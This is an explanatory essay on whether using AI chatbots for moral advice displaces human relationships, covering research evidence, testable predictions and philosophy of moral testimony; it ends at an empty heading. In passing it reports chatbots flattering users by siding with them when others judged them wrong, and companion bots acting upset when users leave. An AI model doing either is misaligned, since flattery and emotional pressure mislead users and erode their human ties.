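# Could Reliance on AI for Moral Guidance Displace Human Relationships and Community, and What Evidence Would Show It?

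## What the worry is and what displacement means

Moral guidance is help with what one ought to do, how to judge oneself or other people, or how to find meaning in life or in suffering. People have long looked for it among relatives, friends, clergy and counsellors. Many now also look for it in AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classed roughly 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations as requests for personal guidance, in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and that about half of those turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Researchers, religious leaders and AI developers disagree about whether this habit weakens the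 ties between people, strengthens them or has no effect.

### A question about a care home

Suppose a woman's mother keeps falling and has broken bones. She can no longer live alone safely but refuses to move in with her daughter, and the family can't afford round-the-clock help at home. Should the daughter move her into a care home? A psychologist recounts a very similar decision in *How Family Caregivers Can Deal With Guilt Over Placing a Family Member*, published by AARP, the US organisation for older people. Although that mother agreed to go, the psychologist felt overwhelming guilt and wondered whether the children's college savings should have paid for more care at home.

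Suppose the daughter rings her sister, who has a stake in the answer. The sister may offer to take their mother at weekends, or she may think the daughter is giving up too soon. After the call, each knows what the other thinks.

A priest would draw on a tradition to answer the question. In the Catholic advice column *Am I failing to honor my mother*, Fr. Joe answered a reader in this position by quoting the Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching, on families who cannot care for their old and sick. He said that a nursing home can be a way of honouring a parent, but that the duty continues after the move and the whole family should keep visiting.

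The daughter could also type the question into a chatbot at midnight. Within seconds it would lay out and compare her options, and perhaps add a few kind words about guilt. It might work through with her what she owes her mother and her own children, which is called direct engagement. Or it might suggest that she talk to her sister or her priest, which is called referral. Unless she followed that suggestion, neither of them would know she had asked.

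### The worry and the reply to it

People can worry about displacement without thinking that chatbots give bad advice. Hard moral questions are among the best reasons to call someone. But a chatbot costs little, is available at any hour and shows no disappointment in the person asking, so using it is easier each time and often sensible. Over years, these choices add up to fewer conversations with other people. A sister who no longer hears about a problem stops offering to help, and in time stops sharing her own troubles. A priest whom nobody consults doesn't know who needs a visit. Eventually, even someone who has never used a chatbot finds fewer people ready to talk about moral questions.

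Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, trace a similar path in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, from individual habit to weaker relationships to a weaker social fabric. They also give a reason why developers may not notice the problem. Companies train chatbots largely on whether users liked a reply, which carries little information about those users' friendships years later. Haupt (2026) interviewed Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology expert, for *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*. Wood believes the shift is already under way and that conversations people used to have with neighbours, in clubs or in faith communities "are being rerouted into chatbots". Karthik Sarma, a physician and health AI scientist in the same article, is more cautious. He says that researchers have not yet measured what such outsourcing does to relationships, but that this does not mean nothing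 is happening.

The opposing view starts from people who would otherwise have asked nobody. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions among people who had no human guide and used chatbots to think about faith and the direction of their lives. One participant wrote, "I'll take AI over nothing." Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. Some young people in England told pollsters they had no one else to talk to, according to AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025). If most moral questions put to AI come from people like these, AI is displacing few conversations with family or friends, because most of those conversations would not have happened anyway.

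Real cases can fit both pictures at once. In *Need spiritual guidance?*, Bharath (2026) reports on a family in Chennai, India, who lost a 27-year-old daughter in a car crash. They sought help from a well-known guru, who told the mother that karma had caused the death. Hurt by this, the family turned to ChatGPT. They have since found a kinder guru, but they still use the chatbot because his time is limited. AI did not stop them from turning to human teachers, but nobody can know whether they would have found the second guru sooner without it.

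### Four claims that people run together

The worry is really a chain of four claims:

1. People ask AI moral questions.
2. As a result, they ask other people less.
3. Their relationships suffer for it.
4. Their communities suffer too.

Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence of the next. People can ask AI for a lot of guidance without asking other people for less. *The rise of the AI gut check* (Tuoi Tre News) describes Katie Moran, a New Jersey woman who talked with ChatGPT for a week before leaving her boyfriend and also confided in her friends and family. Religious people may be especially likely to add AI to their other sources of guidance without giving any up. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) points out that they routinely consult several sources of moral guidance, including clergy, scripture and their own reflection.

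Asking people for advice less often also does not have to damage a relationship. The daughter may stop discussing the care home with her sister but still see her just as often. A friend who has heard about the same divorce nine times may be glad not to hear about it again. Some advice is also not worth having, as the family in Chennai found with their first guru.

Relationships can also suffer while communities carry on. Two sisters may drift apart while their parish stays as full as ever, and the lonelier one may start going to church more. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warns against substituting AI for relationships, and separately names painful consequences for individuals and damage to the "social, cultural and political fabric of society".

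The later claims can also hold when an earlier one fails. A man might talk to his friends as much as ever and still fall out with his wife because a chatbot kept telling him he was right. This would be a case of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and praise the user more than is warranted. Or if each of 200 parishioners took one question a year to a chatbot instead of to their priest, none would notice a change in their own friendships, but the priest would lose 200 conversations through which he knew his parish. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation, observes that clergy, texts and communities have always stood between believers and the forces they trust. Losses like the priest's would affect these intermediaries first.

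### Moral guidance and its neighbours

People also use chatbots for factual advice, emotional support and companionship, which are close to moral guidance but distinct from it. Factual advice is about how things are, such as which homes have a free room or whether residents fall less often there. Emotional support can ease the daughter's guilt without addressing whether she has done wrong. Companionship is company for its own sake, with the chatbot as something like a friend or partner. The daughter is seeking moral guidance when she asks whether she *ought* to move her mother, or whether doing so makes her a bad daughter.

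These distinctions blur in practice. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) studied posts from an online forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, and found that most of the dilemmas combined at least two topics, such as family and money. People who seek moral advice also often want "intimacy more than instruction", according to Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, so a request for a verdict may partly be a request for closeness. Moral advice does differ from other advice in one way, according to the same article. A claim such as "stealing is bad" feels more like a fact than a preference, which can make advice with a lot of moral justification unusually compelling.

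This mixing makes the evidence harder to interpret. The survey behind the Oxford Internet Institute's *Large language models in the UK* put talking through problems and asking for help with decisions into one category, personal and emotional support. Anthropic has separate categories for ethics and spirituality but files each conversation under its most prominent topic, so the daughter's question could easily be filed under health or finance. Most studies of AI and human ties measure emotional support, companionship or AI use in general, so their results apply to moral guidance only to the extent that the daughter's question resembles what their participants were doing.

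### Displacement and related terms

Displacement is a fall in contact with other people, or in reliance on them, that happens because people use AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms. In the direct form, AI replaces someone the user would have asked for help, as when the daughter does not ring her sister. In the incidental form, AI takes over a task that would have involved other people along the way. If a chatbot draws up the shortlist of care homes, the daughter may never talk to another family in a waiting room. The paper also describes an opposite possibility, in which AI saves people time and they spend some of it on each other.

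Supplementation means using AI in addition to human contact, or where there would have been none, without reducing that contact. The word "substitute" can describe either supplementation or displacement. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* reports that some people use chatbots as a substitute for therapy they cannot afford, reach or trust. This is displacement for people who would otherwise have seen a therapist, even reluctantly, but not for those who could never have paid for one.

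The displacement rate is the number of questions, out of every 100 put to AI, that would otherwise have gone to a person. Even at a low rate, someone can still lose most of their moral conversations with friends. Suppose a man used to bring ten moral questions a year to his friends and now puts 100 a year to a chatbot because asking is so easy. If his displacement rate is 8, then 92 of his questions replaced no conversation, as the opposing view holds, but he has still lost eight of his ten yearly conversations with friends.

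Reliance means regularly using a source of advice, and it may be harmless, as it often is when people rely on a rabbi or an older brother. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to stop, or that continues though it harms them. Displacement requires neither, since a woman might consult a chatbot only once, on a night when she would otherwise have called her sister.

People who rely on AI for moral guidance may lose confidants and social connection. A confidant is someone with whom a person discusses matters important to them. Social connection is the number and quality of a person's ties and how often they are in contact. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking such ties, so a chatbot might make someone feel less lonely even as they have less contact with other people.

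### How researchers look for it

Every claim about displacement depends on a counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have done if the AI had not been available. Nobody can observe this directly, because no one can both ask a chatbot and not ask it on the same night. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts do not show whom users would have asked instead. Whether AI looks harmful or helpful can also depend on the alternative chosen for comparison. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, gives the example of a chatbot that might seem harmful compared with one set of alternatives but helpful compared with brooding alone.

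Researchers can get closer with a panel study, in which they question the same people several times without assigning anyone to use AI. If people who start asking AI for advice in January have fewer confidants by July, the order of events at least fits displacement. But a bereavement in December could explain both changes. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that observation alone cannot separate the effects of AI from existing differences between its users and other people.

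A randomised trial deals with that problem by using chance to decide which participants talk to a chatbot about their problems for a month and which do something else. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike, on average, in family size, faith, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot. A deactivation experiment is a randomised trial in which some existing users give up the technology for a set time.

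Even a good trial can miss spillover, the effect of one person's AI use on people who did not choose it, such as the friend who is no longer asked for advice. Tappin raises the related difficulty that once nearly everyone uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy with one too, so the counterfactual has changed.

Researchers usually report the difference between groups as an effect size, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around the average. This lets readers compare studies that use different questionnaires. Suppose a loneliness questionnaire runs from 20 to 80 points, the average score is 40, and about two thirds of people score between 30 and 50. The standard deviation is then 10 points. If a month with a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, the chatbot group would average 42 and the comparison group 40. If one person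 were picked at random from each group, the chatbot user would be the lonelier of the two about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot had no effect. A simple trial needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small. The average also doesn't show who was affected. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that everyone became 2 points lonelier, or that one person in ten became 20 points lonelier and the rest did not change.

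## How asking AI could weaken ties between people, or strengthen them

### Why people ask AI instead of a person

Chatbots are available at any hour and cost little or nothing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who liked getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, someone who saw a therapist only every month or two talked to AI between sessions.

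But many people who could ask someone prefer not to. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 62% said they did not want to burden or worry another person and 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so at least 22% cited the burden without saying they lacked a trusted person. Fewer said they could not afford professional help (31%) or could not get it soon enough (29%), and 28% thought their problem wasn't serious enough for a professional. That last reason probably applies to moral questions too, since few people would make an appointment with a priest to ask whether they had been rude to a neighbour.

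Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, studied a use of AI closer to moral guidance. They interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle difficulties with partners, friends and family. One man said that asking people for help made him feel he owed them a favour. Another had noticed that people grew impatient when he repeated himself.

Several of those interviewed also wanted an impartial adviser. One woman sometimes wondered whether she had done something wrong, but she expected friends and family to back her whatever she did and believed that only AI would give her an objective answer. She may have been mistaken. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a test using forum posts in which most human readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. AI models took the poster's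 side in 51% of cases. Users may not notice this, according to Stanford University (2026), because the models rarely say outright that the user is right and instead agree in neutral, academic-sounding language.

People also value AI for its privacy, often meaning privacy from those they know. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a user of the companion app Replika reasons that a bot will never tell anybody. Some LGBTQ+ people in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) valued this privacy when they were not yet open about their identity. Others had doubts. One feared that the government might use a chatbot to track transgender people, and another felt that discussing a partner's intimate life with AI would violate that partner's consent. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) saw AI as outside their social circle, so they could take religious guidance from it without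 harming their reputation. A parishioner who has had an affair might avoid his priest for the same reason.

People's reasons for asking AI give some clue to what they would have done without it. The daughter deciding about her mother's care home might ask a chatbot because her sister is asleep, and still ring her sister in the morning. If she asks it to spare her sister the worry, AI has displaced a conversation only if she would otherwise have rung, however reluctantly, rather than kept the question to herself. Many of Wan and Hwang's participants described AI as a last resort, and one had turned to it because she had already asked other people and their answers had not satisfied her.

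### Replacement and path dependence

The simplest way AI could weaken ties is by replacing conversations between people, as when the daughter asks a chatbot instead of ringing her sister. She then also misses the family news and perhaps an offer to visit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conversational sufficiency" for the feeling of having already talked a problem through enough. Someone who feels this may not raise the problem again, even with a person who would gladly discuss it.

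A Buddhist forum user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* described a grieving friend who had begun spending hours a day with ChatGPT and skipping their usual weekend visits to Buddhist centres. The forum user thought the conversations were healing in the short term but was unsure about the long term. Grief alone can keep people at home, so the story doesn't establish that AI caused the missed visits.

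Asking AI instead of a person can happen once and go no further, but it can also become a habit through path dependence, in which earlier choices make later ones more likely. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, apply this idea to how people choose whom to confide in. Someone tells a colleague about a personal struggle, gets a warm response and goes back to that colleague the next time. As that relationship grows, it crowds out other possible confidants.

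With AI, the sequence might begin when the daughter tries a chatbot because her sister isn't answering, though she doubts it can help with guilt. The reply is better than she expected, so she thinks of the chatbot sooner when the next problem comes. By spring it may have a record of the whole story, while her sister would need an hour to catch up. Asking the chatbot has become easier and going back to her sister has become harder, though neither woman chose this. If her sister had answered on the first night, the daughter might have formed a habit of calling her instead.

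Shi and colleagues expect path dependence to be stronger with AI than with people, because a chatbot is never tired or busy. They add that companies have reason to encourage return visits, and that sycophancy and memory of past conversations help bring users back. One Christian in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* found ChatGPT's faith-based guidance helpful, and for that reason worried about turning to it more than to God when prayers seemed to go unanswered.

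People can also start turning to AI for moral guidance without meaning to ask for personal advice. Shi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks AI to draft an apology and, in explaining why, reveals guilt about a fight with a partner. The daughter might begin by asking for a comparison of care-home fees. To get a more useful answer, she mentions that her mother cried when they visited. The chatbot responds to that as well as to the fees, and she types, "Am I being selfish?" She has moved from a task to a moral question in three messages. A survey that asked directly whether she takes moral guidance from AI could miss her, because she might not think of herself as someone who does.

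Good experiences with AI may not always lead to more use. In Wan and Hwang's study, participants who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned to handle such situations themselves, and others had grown wary of relying on it. Participants who saw little effect on their relationships were more likely to keep using it, partly because they found the conversations comforting. Twenty-six people's accounts of their own habits cannot establish a general pattern, but they suggest that it matters whether users learn something they can apply without the chatbot.

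### Raised standards, lost practice and lost roles

AI could also damage a relationship without reducing contact, by changing what people expect from each other. The daughter types a few lines to a chatbot and gets a patient, sympathetic reply that fits her problem. Her sister interrupts, misunderstands and brings up an old quarrel. The daughter used to accept this as a normal part of talking to her sister, but now she sees it as a failing. She comes away less satisfied, even though the conversation was no worse than their earlier ones. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that effortless understanding from AI raises people's expectations of human relationships in this way. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user who said a chatbot had made it "harder for real people to meet my expectations".

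People may not judge friends and chatbots by the same standard, just as they don't usually think less of a friend for being slower than a calculator. The argument holds only if users experience the chatbot's replies as the same kind of thing they want from a friend, which seems more likely for sympathy than for a list of care homes. Moral guidance falls somewhere between the two, depending on whether the person mainly wants a verdict or wants someone to understand.

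Losing practice at asking for and giving advice weakens ties more slowly. Asking for advice requires a person to choose a good moment, admit to a fault and hear out an unwelcome reply. Giving it requires skills such as knowing when to disagree. People who take their problems to AI practise these skills less and get worse at them, and their next difficult conversation goes badly enough to put them off trying again. Denton and colleagues warn that handing interpersonal problems to AI may weaken the skills that relationships require. Anat Perry, a social psychologist interviewed by Scientific American, makes a similar argument about "social friction", the discomfort of hearing what other people really think. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she says.

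Philosophers have a related idea called moral deskilling, in which people's moral judgement declines because technology takes away occasions to practise it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) traces the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor and notes that the literature still consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. AI could also teach these skills. One of Wan and Hwang's participants noticed that chatbot replies began with empathy, gave reasons for it and then made suggestions. She copied the pattern, acknowledging the other person's good intentions before politely giving her own view.

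Finally, the people who used to give advice may lose that role, which is why the sister offers less help and the priest knows less about his parish. They may feel less needed without knowing why people have stopped calling.

A workplace offers a parallel. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Staff now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. Others were glad not to take up colleagues' time, and about half reported no change in how they worked with colleagues.

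The share of questions that people send to AI is a poor guide to what their colleagues lose, because people may also ask more questions overall. One employee reported sending 80–90% of questions to Claude but also asking far more than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now sends 90% of all questions to AI. If the total has risen to 30, colleagues get three, but if it has risen to 100, they still get ten. Those ten may also be harder, because AI has dealt with the routine ones. By analogy, a friend might hear about fewer moral problems but more serious ones, which could make the friendship deeper or just more tiring.

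### Four routes to stronger ties

Using AI to rehearse a conversation can strengthen ties, the opposite effect of lost practice. Before ringing her sister, the daughter uses a chatbot to work out what she wants to say and how her sister might take it. She feels calmer and rings sooner than she would have, and they avoid their usual quarrel. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) called her relationship with an AI companion "a trial run" for human ones, although a minority in that study became less comfortable with people. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes Noora, a chatbot built to let autistic adults practise conversations.

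Some of Wan and Hwang's interviews suggest how this could work for moral questions, which often depend on another person's motives. One woman who had lost all her money to a scam took her parents' reaction as blame. AI suggested that they were probably worried about her. She later explained her feelings to them, they responded with understanding, and she has confided in them more since. Another participant nearly cried when she learned that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her.

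Rehearsal strengthens a tie only if the real conversation follows. The daughter may feel so much better after practising that she never rings. If she does ring, the advice may make the conversation smoother by avoiding the real disagreement. A few of Wan and Hwang's participants worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems in a relationship.

AI can also help when nobody is available. This alone is only supplementation, and a tie grows stronger only if something else follows. A man who has moved to a new city might ask AI about a crisis of faith, feel less ashamed of his doubts, and then find the courage to visit a local congregation. One forum user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* similarly recommended chatbots as a first step for people with social phobia. Help from AI might also take pressure off a person's only confidant, so that the friendship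 survives a long illness or divorce. But the man in the new city might equally find the chatbot sufficient and stop looking for a congregation.

Moral guidance is a poor example of how AI might free time for other people, a possibility Zhao and colleagues raise. When the daughter calls her sister about the care home, she is already spending time with her family. AI would have to save her time on other tasks, such as filling in the admission forms. Even then, people might spend the extra hour on more work or on their phones, and Anthropic could not tell how its own staff had used the time they saved.

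AI can strengthen ties most directly by encouraging users to talk to someone. When the daughter asks whether she is selfish, the chatbot discusses it with her, then asks whether her sister knows how torn she feels and offers to help with a message. She sends one and gets a kind reply. Next time she may think of her sister first, in which case path dependence strengthens a human relationship. In *Relationship-Centered Care*, Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026) want mental-health apps to include a feature for drafting a message to someone the user trusts. They accept that steering people away from emotional engagement with AI could harm those who have no human support.

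It is hard to tell from users' reports whether a chatbot's encouragement leads them to contact other people. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, those whose chatbots had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to say they had contacted someone they trusted. But people with close friends may mention them more, which would prompt the suggestion. Some products discourage contact with other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes companion chatbots that act upset when a user says they will be away, which can make an offline relationship feel like a betrayal.

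### What each route predicts

Each route implies something that researchers could observe if it operates, and something else if it does not.

| Route | If it operates | If it does not | Study able to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | People take fewer moral questions to others once they use AI, and more when they lose access to it | They ask others as often as before, and the questions to AI are extra | Randomised trial or deactivation experiment that counts questions put to people |
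| Path dependence | A helpful first answer makes people likelier to choose AI next time, and the preference grows with use | The first answer has no lasting effect on whom they ask | Randomised trial that varies the first experience and tracks later choices for months |
| Raised standards | Users become less satisfied with friends and relatives, even if they see them as often | Their satisfaction stays the same | Randomised trial comparing a very affirming chatbot with a neutral one and with no chatbot |
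| Lost practice | Over months or years, users get worse at asking for advice, giving it and handling disagreement | These skills hold steady or improve | Long randomised trial, or a panel study, in which observers rate real conversations without knowing who uses AI |
| Lost role | Friends, elders and clergy receive fewer questions and know less about other people's troubles | They hear as much as before | Repeated surveys of the people who give advice, comparing communities where AI use grows quickly and slowly |
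| Rehearsal | Users hold more of the difficult conversations they had planned, and the other person also thinks they went better | They hold no more of them, or feel that practising was enough | Randomised trial that follows up with both people |
| Help where no one is available | People without a confidant later have more contact with others | Their contact does not change, or they stop looking for company | Randomised trial that first records whom each participant could have asked |
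| Saved time | Time spent on tasks falls and time with other people rises | The saved time goes to work, screens or rest | Randomised trial or deactivation experiment with time diaries |
| Encouragement | Users contact someone more often after a chatbot suggests it | They contact people no more often than users who got no suggestion | Randomised trial of two versions of one chatbot, with and without the suggestion |

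Timing can help distinguish some of these routes. If AI has only replaced the daughter's calls to her sister, the calls should resume within days of her losing access to the chatbot. If she has also lost practice, or her sister has stopped expecting to hear from her, the calls may resume slowly or not at all. So if a two-week deactivation experiment found no increase in calls, AI might have displaced nothing, or the change might have become hard to reverse.

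AI can also weaken some people's ties and strengthen others' without changing the average. Suppose that among 100 users, 30 have two fewer conversations a month with family and friends because AI replaces them, 20 have three more because they rehearse with AI, and the other 50 do not change. The group loses 60 conversations and gains 60, so the average effect is zero even though AI has changed the social lives of half the group.

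## What moral advice from a person offers besides an answer

Displacement is a harm only if something valuable is lost along with the conversations that AI replaces. Bad answers would be an obvious loss, but better AI could fix that. If the daughter's chatbot advised her about the care home as wisely as her wisest friend could, would she still lose anything by asking it instead of the friend?

Before such chatbots existed, Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions on demand, much as a map app gives directions. Few people mind depending on a map app, but Howell thought there was something wrong with depending on the moral app, even if some advisers really do know the moral truth, and tried to explain what.

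### Taking someone's word for what is right

Moral testimony is one person telling another what is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it "pure" when it comes without reasons, as when a friend says only that eating animals is wrong. People disagree about whether to adopt the friend's moral view just because she holds it. Hardly anyone objects to trusting her about whether animals can suffer, or to hearing her reasons and then deciding.

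McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, asks why deferring to another person's moral judgement seems odd. If there are moral facts that are hard to see, some people should be better at seeing them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Part of her explanation is that nobody can check a moral adviser's record independently, the way anyone can check a forecast against the weather. Checking an adviser's past verdicts means relying on one's own moral judgement. The same problem affects tests of AI advisers, because a high score shows only that the AI agrees with whoever wrote the marking scheme. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people have no independent check on their own judgement either, so the lack of one can't be a reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's.

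Hills instead objects that pure testimony leaves a person without moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in a similar but different case. If the chatbot tells the daughter only that she may move her mother, the daughter may come to know that the move is permissible. But when her mother refuses an operation two years later, the daughter will be no better prepared to think about it.

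Understanding also matters to Hills because she thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. In a 2009 paper that Sliwa quotes, Hills concluded that adults have strong reasons not to take anyone else's word on moral questions, even an expert's. In her milder 2013 survey, she describes trusting pure testimony as typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

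Howell locates the problem in the person's character. A belief taken from an app may lack the feelings and motives that usually come with it, so someone could learn that other people's suffering matters and still not care. Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. A priest who works out what a parishioner's own values imply acts as a "moral calculator", which is only somewhat troubling. It is more troubling if the parishioner doesn't know which values the priest used, and most troubling if he adopts a new value purely on the priest's word. Chatbot users may often be in the middle case. The daughter knows roughly what her sister cares about, but she can't easily tell which values shaped the chatbot's reply.

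Sliwa defends deference by pointing out how ordinary it is. In one of her examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. They would gain if the answer were yes, so they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. Other people ask because the friend has had more practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to spot unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples of deference have other explanations, so that a man who phones a friend to find out whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know. Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires deferring to a better judge.

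These defences would also apply to a good AI adviser, but only under conditions that current chatbots may not meet. The engaged couple need someone who doesn't share their bias, and a sycophantic chatbot tends to adopt it. Sliwa also accepts that testimony can't settle controversial questions, just as one expert can't settle whether a painting is a real Monet when other experts disagree. Someone who asks three friends about eating meat will probably learn that people disagree about it, while someone who asks one chatbot will learn this only if the reply mentions it.

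None of these arguments gives a reason to prefer people as such. A sister who says "just do it, you've done enough" gives pure testimony, while a chatbot that explains its answer and responds to objections gives the daughter reasons to weigh. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. If so, what the daughter learns depends more on how she uses the advice than on who or what gives it.

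### Whether moral skill fades without practice

Someone might understand each decision and still get worse at making them. Shannon Vallor, the philosopher behind the idea of moral deskilling, made this argument in a 2015 article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. She holds that good moral judgement depends on skills, such as noticing what a situation calls for, that people acquire through repeated practice. Fewer people learned crafts after machines took over the work. If technology also takes over people's opportunities to practise moral skills, those skills may fade or never develop. Vallor had earlier argued, along similar lines, that people who hand over the care of the old and sick to robots can lose what caring would have taught them.

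She doesn't think the decline is inevitable and allows that technology could also improve moral skills. In *Technology and the Virtues*, she looks for guidance in several traditions, including those of Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhism (Cosson, 2020, *Tool Without A Handle*).

Whether chatbots cause moral deskilling depends on how much practice they take away. The daughter still has to tell her mother, choose the home and keep visiting, all of which exercise moral skill. A man who took every hard question to his priest got little practice at deciding even before he switched to AI. Someone who never reflected on such questions may now start to. Deskilling is a greater concern for teenagers, who may not have acquired the skills yet.

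An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, applies a similar argument to Claude. Anthropic has held more than a dozen meetings with religious and philosophical leaders, partly to discuss what character Claude should have. The essay criticizes the company for having no comparable account of how Claude shapes its users' character. When the essay's author asked what Claude must leave its users able to do, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not measured whether people think better once Claude is no longer there. He suggested that Claude might sometimes send them back to their diaries, friends or families.

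According to the essay, the danger grows as the advice improves, because better answers are harder to resist and deferring to them feels like good judgement. If so, a chatbot as wise as the wisest friend would be more likely to weaken its users' skills than a mediocre one. But wise friends and good teachers are also hard to resist, and the essay accepts that they can leave people better able to judge for themselves by working through a problem together. It offers no evidence that Claude's users are losing the ability to judge for themselves. It also doesn't list the abilities they should keep, though Hills's account of moral understanding could supply such a list. Researchers could test users without the chatbot by asking them to explain a decision they had made with its help and then to judge a slightly different case.

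### Advisers that answer and advisers that question

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that would learn a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. They modelled it on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. People often fail to live up to their own values because they are biased and lack information. The software would help them follow those values without imposing anyone else's.

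In Howell's terms, this adviser is a moral calculator, and it works best when people already know what they value and how much. The daughter knows that she wants to honour her mother and protect her children, but not how much each should count now, and she may find out only by talking about it. The adviser would also make a selfish user more consistently selfish unless its designers set limits, but then it would no longer work from the user's values alone.

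Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that this kind of adviser leaves its user too passive. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they proposed a system that would mainly ask questions. It would also supply facts, point out vague concepts and gaps in reasoning, and leave the conclusion to the user. It might ask the daughter what she thinks she promised her mother, and whether she would blame a friend who made the same choice.

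This proposal deals well with the worries about understanding and skill, because the user does most of the reasoning, but it has practical problems. The choice of questions can steer someone almost as firmly as an answer. Questions about promises, for example, lead the daughter in a different direction from questions about her children. A tired person who wants a verdict can also easily switch to a chatbot that will give one. Even if the proposal worked perfectly, the daughter could come to understand her duties very well without her sister learning that anything was wrong.

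### What comes with a human adviser

If the sister tells the daughter to go ahead and their mother is miserable in the home, the sister will have to face the consequences at every family gathering, which gives her a reason to be careful. RAND similarly associates religious institutions with centuries of accountability. A chatbot has nothing to lose. Its developer can be sued or lose customers, which may discourage a pattern of bad advice, but one poor judgement about one family will rarely lead to either. The daughter is accountable too, because in three months her sister will notice whether she is still visiting. A chatbot could send reminders, but she could turn them off.

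AI does better on information about the asker's life. A chatbot that stores a year of conversations may have more detail about the daughter's worries than her priest does, but it has only what she has told it. Her sister has known their mother for decades and may remember that their mother was happy in hospital because she had company. The sister also knows that the daughter blames herself for everything. More data, such as the family's messages, could narrow this gap, though the daughter might not want to hand them over.

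The sister will also live with the result, and she can change the options by offering her weekends or her money. AI can draw up a rota but can't do any of the caring. But having a stake makes an adviser less impartial, so the person best able to help may not be the best judge of the question. A sister who expects to inherit the house may not want it sold to pay for care. Sliwa's engaged couple had good reason to ask someone with nothing to gain.

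Asking for moral advice can strengthen a bond because it usually means admitting a doubt or a fault, and the other person may then admit one of their own. Some philosophers defend moral deference partly because taking someone's word on a moral matter can build trust in a close relationship. People can also become attached to chatbots and may find comfort in the attachment, but it does not bring them closer to anyone else.

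Advisers also learn from giving advice. To answer well, the sister has to work out what she thinks children owe their parents and put it into words. Hills counts both abilities as part of moral understanding, and the sister may need them when her husband's father falls ill. In the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish legal debate, Rabbi Hanina says that he learned much from his teachers, more from his colleagues and most of all from his students. A chatbot that answers the daughter doesn't give the sister this benefit, though it could prompt the daughter to ask her.

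### Counsel and community in religious texts

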